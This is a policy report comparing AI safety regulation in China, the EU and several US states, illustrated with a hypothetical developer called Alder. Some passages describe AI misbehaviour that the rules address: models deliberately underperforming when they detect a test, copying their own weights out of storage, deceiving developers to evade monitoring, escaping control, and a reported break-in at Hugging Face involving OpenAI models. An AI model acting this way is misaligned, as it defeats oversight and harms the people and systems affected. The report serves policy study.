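TC260-003 mentioned more extreme dangers. Providers were to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on the risk that people would use AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. This sentence was in the general provisions in section 4, but the mandatory assessment covered only sections 5 to 8, so a company needed no test questions on self-replication and had no pass mark to meet. The 2025 standard drops the sentence and has no clause on biological or chemical weapons, self-replication or deception of humans.

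Some of the listed risks overlap with severe misuse. An answer that explained how to make a nerve agent could count as promoting terrorism or endangering national security or someone's health, and a careful company would probably include such questions. But the tests assess the model's answers, and a model that has learned to refuse can still have the dangerous knowledge. Executive Order 14110 dealt with this by counting a model as dangerous even if it had safeguards. The Chinese tests also don't measure whether a model can carry out a cyberattack or escape its developer's control, and a bank of questions would be a poor way to measure either.

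### Registration in law, approval in practice

Formally, China has a filing system rather than a licensing system. Article 17 of the Measures refers companies to the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which let a company file up to ten working days after starting its service. Article 23 requires a permit only where another law or administrative regulation demands one. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* describes a proposal to license high-risk AI in a model law led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, but it has no legal effect.

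The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang considers China's regulation lenient. In a passage that Bit Wise quotes, she reports that, according to lawyers, many firms are "merely required to register" their assessments with local offices of the Cyberspace Administration of China instead of obtaining a licence. Zhang (2024) argues that this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over European and American ones, but at the risk of accidents that regulators are too slow to prevent.

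Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In his account, also quoted by Bit Wise, regulators treated registration more like licensing, withholding their acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed also described this process, in which officials test the model and the company retrains it, sometimes over several rounds. One lawyer said that a company can't really "fail". It just keeps adjusting the model and trying again, and presumably never receives a formal refusal that it could challenge.

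Sheehan's reading fits public chatbots better. A simple register wouldn't need test accounts, and entering it shouldn't take months. In February 2026, Beijing officials presented an average filing time of two months as an improvement and credited one-on-one guidance for companies, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Zhang's reading is more accurate for apps that only call a filed model. The lawyers' accounts also date from 2024, when the procedures were changing constantly, and some of them contradicted each other.

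The number of filings has grown quickly. Bit Wise gives a total of 190 models in August 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 services by the end of 2025. The CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), lists 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps as of 31 October 2026. These totals don't show whether filing is easy or hard, because the CAC publishes only successful filings, and the totals would look much the same if filing were hard but most companies got through eventually.

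The Measures impose two of the five kinds of testing rule: a duty to test and a duty to report the results. In practice, the CAC adds testing by a government evaluator and, for most public chatbots, approval before release. Because these additions come from how officials handle filings, the CAC could relax them without amending the Measures. Its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised in August 2024 to streamline the filing of large models and reduce companies' compliance costs. A statute could instead give approval a firmer legal basis. According to Merits & Tree, China's planning agency announced in July 2026 that it would speed up work on a general AI law.

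### Labels and companion chatbots

The Interim Measures require providers to explain whom the service is for and to label generated content such as images and video, but they do not require every chatbot to identify itself as a machine. More detailed labelling measures have applied since 1 September 2025, along with GB 45438-2025, a standard that, unlike the one on safety tests, is mandatory. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, it sets out formats for visible labels and for hidden labels in a file's metadata.

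In Shanghai, a picture from Alder Chat would therefore need both a visible label and a machine-readable one. The EU also requires machine-readable marks, but it requires visible labels only for deepfakes and certain texts.

Separate rules now cover chatbots that act as companions. The CAC published a draft on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026 (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*, 2026). On 10 April 2026, the CAC and four other departments issued the final Interim Measures for the Management of Human-like AI Interaction Services, which took effect on 15 July (City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026).

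The rules apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, question answering, work assistants and study tools are exempt unless they also offer that kind of interaction (Hong Kong China News Agency, *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法*, 2026). Alder Chat would be exempt as a homework helper, but the rules would cover a virtual friend if Alder added one that asked about the user's day and offered comfort every evening.

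Providers must take effective measures to tell users that they are interacting with AI. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, the provider must give further reminders, for example in a pop-up window, that AI is generating the conversation.

The rules also ban providers from offering virtual partners or relatives to minors and from emotionally manipulating users into unreasonable decisions, according to Zhang Wenjia and Cai Muhan (2026) in *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规*. Providers may not aim to replace users' social lives or get them addicted.

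A provider must send a safety assessment to the provincial CAC in certain cases, including when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. A new app would normally meet those thresholds only after launch. The December draft also called for an assessment at launch. Even without a launch assessment, the 2023 Measures and their filing system still cover a public companion chatbot that generates its own replies. Of the 133 services that completed the national filing in September and October 2026, the CAC identified one as a human-like interactive service.

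## EU duties for general-purpose models, from 2025

The EU duties that began to apply on 2 August 2025 fall on providers of general-purpose models, whereas China's rules cover public AI services. The strictest EU duties apply to providers of the most capable models, who must test them for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of human control over AI. These providers must also report to the AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, but they don't need its approval to launch a model.

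### What every provider must do

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by the range of tasks it can perform, which is hard to measure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore add a numerical guide. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly 10^23 operations. The Commission would not treat a model that only transcribes speech as general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 operations.

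The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online edition of the provision as it stood in July 2026, lists four duties. Every provider must:

- write technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do, and to meet their own legal duties;
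- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights holders who have opted out of text and data mining;
- publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

The public is entitled only to the summary. Article 53 requires a provider to document its testing but doesn't prescribe any test. Executive Order 14110 similarly made companies report whatever red-teaming they had done. Under Article 54, a provider outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before it releases a model there.

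A company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of the modified version. As a guide, the European Commission treats the company as the provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Alder-1 took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, so the travel agency could fine-tune it with up to 4 × 10^25 operations and remain the provider of only its booking assistant. If the agency can't find out or estimate Alder-1's training compute, the limit falls to a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the limit for now, so the duties for the model will normally stay with Alder.

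### Open-source and older models

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and change the model. If the licence is free and open-source, and the developer also publishes the architecture and instructions for use, it doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for downstream companies. If it is based outside the EU, it doesn't need a representative there either. The developer must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the training summary, because open weights reveal little about the training data.

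The conditions are stricter than the everyday meaning of "open source". A licence that allows only research, or that requires large companies to ask for separate permission, does not qualify. Meta's Llama licences, for example, have required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate licence from Meta. The developer also cannot charge for the model. The European Commission counts it as charging if people can use the model only on the developer's own website and see paid advertisements there. Developers may still sell optional support and set proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses.

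The open-source exception doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, which are arguably harder to control when released openly. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't withdraw them or stop someone from removing the safeguards.

Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They don't have to retrain these models if that is impossible or would be disproportionately burdensome, but they must disclose and justify the gaps. The Commission treats everything that a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. So a version that the provider fine-tuned and released in 2026 can apparently keep the 2027 deadline if the original was on the market in time, but a model from a new pre-training run can't.

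### The systemic-risk class

The Act defines a systemic risk as a large-scale danger to matters such as public health, security or fundamental rights. The risk must be specific to capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Article 51 presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations in total.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives:

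6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

The model's training compute is 3.6 times the EU threshold but 36 per cent of California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Its provider therefore has the EU's heaviest duties for general-purpose models, but the model is not a frontier model under SB 53.

The developer can check the figure against its hardware records by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the average share of that speed the chips achieved. For example, 16,000 chips that each peak at 10^15 operations per second and run for 65 days at 40 per cent of that speed also perform about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The European Commission accepts any method the provider believes is accurate to within 30 per cent.

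The total includes more than the main training run. If a developer generates 100 private training examples with AI and keeps the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100. It doesn't have to count safety tests, failed experiments or the training of a "parent" model in distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. A distilled model could therefore be very capable and still fall below 10^25. Article 51 can still cover it, because the threshold creates only a presumption. The European Commission can itself also designate a model, and says the model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

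Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their compute before a large training run, so Alder would normally have to notify the Commission about Alder-1 before the model existed. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the Commission publishes a list of the models in this class.

Alder can argue in its notification that Alder-1 is not among the most advanced models, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't argue that Alder-1 refuses dangerous requests, because the Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason for leaving a model out of the class. The most advanced models also keep improving, so a company that trains a model with 3.6 × 10^25 operations today has a better case than one that did so in 2024.

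The 10^25 threshold may no longer be sensible. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice assumed that the duties would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. But in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, speed up challenges and consider measures of capability. The Commission can change the number without a new vote on the Act, but its *Article 51*, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, still has 10^25.

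### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the additional duties for this class. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, another term for red-teaming;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
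- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The Article doesn't list any tests, set a pass mark or give a date for sending results to the AI Office. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, supplies much of this detail. Its chapters on transparency and copyright help providers comply with Article 53. Its safety and security chapter concerns Article 55, so it matters only for models with systemic risk.

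A signatory first writes a safety framework. For each main risk, the framework sets measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and describes the safeguards that each level would require. It also estimates when the company's models will reach the next level. Every signatory must examine four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
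- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

Testing under the chapter is also meant to measure what a model could do without its safeguards, which the Chinese tests mostly don't measure. Testers must try at least as hard as the people who might misuse the model. Where appropriate, they get a version with the fewest safeguards. They also have to reduce the chance that a model deliberately underperforms because it has detected the test. The chapter suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

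The company may release the model only if it concludes that the risks are acceptable, with a margin for error. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, or withhold or restrict the model. Companies set their own risk thresholds, as they did under the Seoul commitments, but the Code also requires them to justify their decisions to a regulator in a Model Report. The report includes all relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The samples let the AI Office check whether the company has interpreted its results fairly.

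Suppose Alder fixes its compute budget for Alder-1 on 2 March 2026, notifies the Commission the same day and plans a launch on 1 September. Its deadlines would be:

| Latest date | What Alder has to do |
|---|---|
| 16 March | Notify the Commission, if it had not already done so |
| 30 March | Approve its safety framework, four weeks after notification |
| Before launch on 1 September | Complete the full risk assessment, including any outside evaluation |
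| 1 September | Give the AI Office the Model Report |
| 22 September | Give the AI Office the full report, if it qualifies for the extension |

The extension is up to 15 business days and is available only if the AI Office considers that Alder is acting in good faith. Alder must provide an interim report without delay. This report explains why Alder considers the risks acceptable but can leave out the detailed test results, so the AI Office may receive those results three weeks after the model's public release.

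After launch, Alder has to update the report before it releases a deliberate change that undermines its original safety case. For its most capable models, it must normally provide an update every six months even without such a change.

The chapter also gives deadlines for first reports on serious incidents. They run from the day the company learns that its model was involved, or has good reason to suspect it:

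- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of secure storage;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

CSET judged that the chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". However, the public receives much less information than the AI Office. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive material.

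### When outside evaluators can stay away

Article 55 doesn't require outside evaluators, but the Code requires the model to be tested by independent experts as well as by the company's own staff, with two exceptions.

One exception is for a model that is no riskier than a suitable reference model. If Alder releases a smaller Alder-1 Mini that scores no higher than Alder-1 on the relevant benchmarks, and finds no other reason to think it more dangerous, it can skip the outside evaluation. This reduces the burden of the low 10^25 threshold, because many of the models just above it will be weaker than models that companies have already assessed. But a model can also qualify as the reference because it was on the market before the Code appeared, in which case it may never have undergone the full assessment.

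The other exception applies when a company can't find a qualified outside evaluator. The company must start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. It must also treat the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when deciding whether to launch, and explain in the Model Report why it had no outside evaluator. The exception makes sense while the market for evaluators is young, but it could also benefit a company whose terms are so unattractive that nobody applies.

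The supply of evaluators was a problem when the duties began. In July 2025, the European Commission acknowledged that the evaluation field was still developing and that evaluators' methods might be inconsistent. The AI Office has since held a workshop on how to judge evaluators' qualifications and independence, the subject of the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

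### Who signed the Code

The Commission's first list of signatories to the Code, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Meta still has to comply with the Act. A provider that doesn't sign the Code must show the AI Office how it meets each duty by other means, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's. The European Commission warns that such a provider may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. The same applies to xAI on copyright and documentation.

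Signing the Code doesn't guarantee that a company complies with the Act, because the Code, unlike a harmonised standard, carries no legal presumption of compliance. The Commission will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, and may reduce a signatory's fine for keeping them. The AI Office probably most needs to examine the companies that haven't signed, but it starts with less information about them.

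### A duty to test, without approval

The Act requires testing and reporting for models with systemic risk, whether or not the provider has signed the Code. But Article 55 does not expressly require providers to do the evaluation before release. That timing is explicit in recital 114, which is part of the Act's explanatory preamble, and in the Code. A recital helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create a duty by itself.

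A provider that tested its model only after release would still have a weak defence. Article 55 requires it to assess and mitigate risks that may come from the release itself, which it can hardly do without examining the model beforehand. The article therefore makes pre-release testing binding in substance, although its wording leaves room for dispute.

Alder doesn't need the AI Office's approval before release. It can send its Model Report on the morning of the launch, and the chatbot can open before anyone at the AI Office has read it. The AI Office will at least have known about Alder-1 for months, since Alder had to notify the Commission when it planned the training run. The AI Office also encourages informal contact during training. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require a recall and seek fines. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers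 from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

The reports' usefulness depends on who reads them. In July 2025 the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter praised the AI Office's staff but wanted it to hire many more people and bring its AI safety unit to 100. They also wanted the Commission to recruit and pay more like the UK's AI Security Institute, which has no regulation to enforce but had hired researchers from leading AI companies.

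Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, raises the more basic objection that providers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that the law doesn't require them to disclose these as decisions. The objection applies only partly to signatories of the Code, which must justify their criteria for acceptable risk and keep a record of key decisions for the AI Office. But signatories still choose the criteria, so two companies could obtain the same result, reach opposite conclusions about release and both follow the Code.

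### Models used only inside the company

Developers often use a model internally before releasing it. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release. Some internal models never reach the public, and a company can use them to write code or help design their successors.

A general-purpose model can cause harm without being on sale. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, as cited in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. The incident revived the question of whether the AI Act covers models used only inside the company that developed them. Pistillo considers the question unsettled.

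The argument that the duties don't cover purely internal models is based on the Act's definitions. The duties apply to a provider that places a model "on the market", which normally means supplying it to someone else in the course of business. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The law firm Weil concludes that the Act generally doesn't cover a purely internal model if it isn't essential to a product or service and doesn't affect individuals' rights.

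This reading is weaker for the most capable models. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), when a provider builds a model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the exemption for internal use applies only if the model also poses no systemic risk. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that frontier companies' internal models are normally part of such systems, because staff use them with tools and permissions. On that view, the Act covers these models unless the company developed and uses them solely for scientific research.

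For models with systemic risk, Apollo Research's interpretation is more persuasive than Weil's, but two gaps remain. First, the Act defines putting a system into service for one's own use as use in the EU, so the definition may not cover a tool that Alder's staff use only in San Francisco. Second, if Alder uses an unreleased model to help design Alder-2, it can describe the work as scientific research, although the purpose is a commercial product. That description becomes harder to defend if the legal and personnel departments use the same model. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle either point.

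The uncertainty is smaller for a model that Alder plans to release. The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to start with the large pre-training run, and the duty to assess systemic risks covers the whole lifecycle. The Code also requires the Model Report to describe how the company has used the model so far, including to develop other models. Companies are most likely to avoid these duties for models they never plan to release, which are also the models outsiders are least likely to know about.

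### High-risk systems and the Digital Omnibus

The Act's high-risk rules apply to systems rather than models. They cover stand-alone uses, such as tools for recruitment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery. Alder Chat isn't normally high-risk, but if a recruitment firm uses Alder-1 to build a tool that ranks job applicants, the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

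The firm will have to complete a conformity assessment before it can sell the tool, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the system. The high-risk rules are also more explicit about timing than Article 55. They require testing before sale, against measures and thresholds that the provider has set in advance.

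For most stand-alone uses, the provider, not an authority, carries out the conformity assessment. Notified bodies take part for some biometric systems and for products that already need outside certification. The recruitment firm would therefore usually decide for itself whether its tool complies, just as Alder decides whether Alder-1 is safe enough. The difference is that the Act sets detailed requirements for the recruitment tool, and selling it without a completed assessment would be unlawful.

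These rules were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in products from August 2027. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them, and the resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry.

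The Omnibus doesn't postpone Articles 51 to 55. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus expands the AI Office's enforcement role and adds new prohibited practices. The Omnibus also gives some providers a short transition period for marking AI-generated content.

The main argument for delay was that European standards bodies had not finished the harmonised standards on time. The Act requires, for example, an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and without a standard the recruitment firm would have to guess what that means for ranking applicants. It could spend heavily on an assessment and then have to repeat it when the standard was published. Several member states had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would supervise the rules.

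Opponents of the delay pointed to the people the rules protect, such as an applicant rejected in 2027, who would not benefit from a better standard in 2028. Civil-society groups, including European Digital Rights, attacked the wider package of digital reforms as a rollback of fundamental rights. Postponement also penalises companies that prepared for the original date, and it may encourage others to wait for another extension. Its effects can outlast the new deadlines, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A later start presumably lets more systems qualify.

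Late standards justified some delay, but they don't explain the dates that legislators chose. The Commission had proposed starting the rules once it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. A&O Shearman (2026) notes that the final law replaced this mechanism with fixed delays. Companies can now plan around known dates, but the rules will start on the latest dates in the original proposal even if the standards are ready a year earlier.

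## US state laws on frontier models and chatbots, 2025 to 2026

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have banned the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The AI Act does not state such a ban so directly. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that make the largest developers publish and follow their own safety policies. None of these laws specifies which tests to run or forbids the release of a dangerous model. The states' chatbot laws are often more specific, and some set how many hours may pass between reminders that the user is talking to a machine.

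### The veto of SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required developers to have a safety protocol before training a model and to be able to shut the model down, according to a California State Assembly analysis (2025). Before release, they would have had to assess the risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to outside auditing. A new state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen them. The attorney general could also have held developers liable if models under their direct control caused harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

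Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill selected models by their cost and the amount of computation used to develop them. He argued that a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous and escape the rules, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model and would have applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions. But he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that California should leave regulation to the federal government.

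Newsom then convened an expert working group, which reported in June 2025. According to the California Assembly, SB 53 was meant to implement the group's recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. His first objection to the vetoed bill applies almost as well to SB 53, because it also selects models by compute and reserves its heavier duties for companies with high revenue. SB 53 differs more from the earlier bill in its requirements, as it has no ban on risky releases, no compulsory audit, no shutdown requirement and no new regulator. The legislature conceded in the text that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that it might then need to pass another law.

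### What SB 53 asks of a developer

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It concerns "catastrophic risk", which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

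- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue, must publish a short report when it releases the model. The report, which need not cover testing, must give a contact address, the release date, the supported languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. The company must also report serious incidents and must not mislead people about catastrophic risk. However, the clause on civil penalties mentions only large developers, so the state apparently can't use it to fine smaller companies for ignoring these duties.

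As a large developer, Alder must publish a safety framework on ten subjects. It must explain how it assesses dangerous capabilities, how it uses the results when deciding on a release, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages risks from using models internally. Those risks include a model getting around the company's oversight. Alder also violates the law if it departs from its framework.

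Suppose Alder's framework promises outside biologists four weeks with every new model before release, but Alder gives them three. A rival called Cedar promises only an internal evaluation of biological risks, using methods it considers proportionate, and spends one afternoon on it. Alder has broken the law and Cedar probably hasn't, even though Alder's model has had far more testing. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, so Alder's would presumably be small.

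The framework can also restrict a release. If Alder's tests show that Alder-1 helps novices produce a dangerous pathogen, SB 53 doesn't itself prohibit the launch. But if Alder has promised in its framework to hold back any model with that ability until its safeguards work, launching before then would be a violation.

One argument for leaving the tests to the companies is that evaluation methods change faster than statutes, so a test that legislators chose in 2025 might be useless by now. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law should still set a minimum standard. The advocacy group wanted companies to be required to have reasonable protections, so that the authorities could act against a company whose promises were inadequate as well as one that broke them. It also wanted agencies to be able to set and update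 standards, whereas under SB 53 the state's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. The criticism is fair, because a company in Cedar's position has little to fear from the law.

### Incidents and whistleblowers

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve harm: death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. Developers normally have 15 days to report, but if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate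 authority, such as the police.

Because California requires actual harm, Alder would not have to report the theft of Alder-1's weights there if nobody had been hurt yet, although that is when a warning would be most useful. A company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice would normally have to report such a theft to the AI Office within five days.

The public will learn little from the reports because they are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised summary of them each year. Companies can also remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from their published frameworks and release reports. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why. They must also keep the full version for five years, but SB 53 doesn't require them to send it to the state.

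The state therefore depends partly on employees to find out about broken promises. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Employees don't need proof as long as they have reasonable cause for their belief. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

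Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates on the investigation. The biologist who runs Alder's weapons tests can use all of these protections, but a software engineer who happens to discover that the company skipped a test has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### New York's RAISE Act, before and after amendment

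New York's legislature passed a much stricter law in June 2025. The original text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". This meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through either weapons of mass destruction or criminal conduct by a model acting on its own.

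The developer would also have had to implement a protocol detailing how it tested for such a risk, and keep records that let outsiders repeat the tests. These provisions came close to a duty to test before release, although the developer would still have designed the tests. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction or a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

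Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her memorandum, in which she complained that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". On 27 March 2026 she signed the amendments, which replaced almost the entire law with a text modelled on SB 53. The new text takes effect on 1 January 2027.

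The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* no longer includes the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the duty to implement appropriate safeguards or the requirement to keep test records detailed enough for the tests to be repeated. It doesn't provide for injunctions, and the maximum penalties are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The reporting rules also no longer cover cases such as the theft of model weights, which the original covered even without an injury if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm.

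Hochul had a point that the ban was vague, because Alder could not have known in advance what probability of a disaster a court would consider reasonable. But legislators could have defined the term or let an agency define it. The duty to keep repeatable test records was already specific, so vagueness doesn't explain why it was removed.

Some amendments strengthened the law, though others weakened it. It now covers incidents with more than 50 victims, where the threshold was previously at least 100. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that legislators also dropped the requirement that harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. They must also explain their safety practices "in detail", which could make it harder for Cedar to publish a vague framework.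 A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules and require additional reports.

Under the amended Act, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without first filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the office's costs. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. This requirement resembles a licence, but the Act doesn't require test results in the statement or let the office refuse it because a model is dangerous. If Alder files on time, reports its results truthfully and follows its own framework, the RAISE Act doesn't stop it from releasing a model it knows is dangerous. Other laws, such as those on liability, might still make the release very expensive.

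### The Illinois audit

Illinois became the third state with a law of this type on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the Act is the first of these laws to require outside audits, and that the Trump administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers. Most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the duties on frameworks and audits follow a year later (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

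The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on the premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The attorney general also receives the redacted copy.

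The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act, which includes following its own framework, but does not have to test any model. The auditor should notice that Alder gave its biologists three weeks instead of four, but would probably find nothing wrong at Cedar. The audit therefore makes broken promises easier to detect without making the promises stricter. It also gives a company that takes its framework seriously some protection against rivals that only pretend to.

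| | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework required from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Whistleblower rules in the Act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Company statement on file before release | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

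### What triggers a chatbot notice

A chatbot that encourages one teenager to harm herself would not meet these laws' threshold of 50 victims. California addressed that kind of danger in SB 243, which Newsom signed on 13 October 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) covers systems that give human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations.

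A committee analysis for the California Legislature contrasted Replika and Character.ai, which are marketed as companions, with general-purpose products such as ChatGPT. But the definition depends on what a system can do, and *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) warns that it may therefore also cover tutors and general assistants. Alder Chat could qualify if it remembers users and talks to them warmly.

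Oregon's SB 1546, enacted on 31 March 2026, defines companion chatbots more narrowly, as those designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, uses a similar test. An assistant that never starts a conversation about feelings would probably fall outside both definitions.

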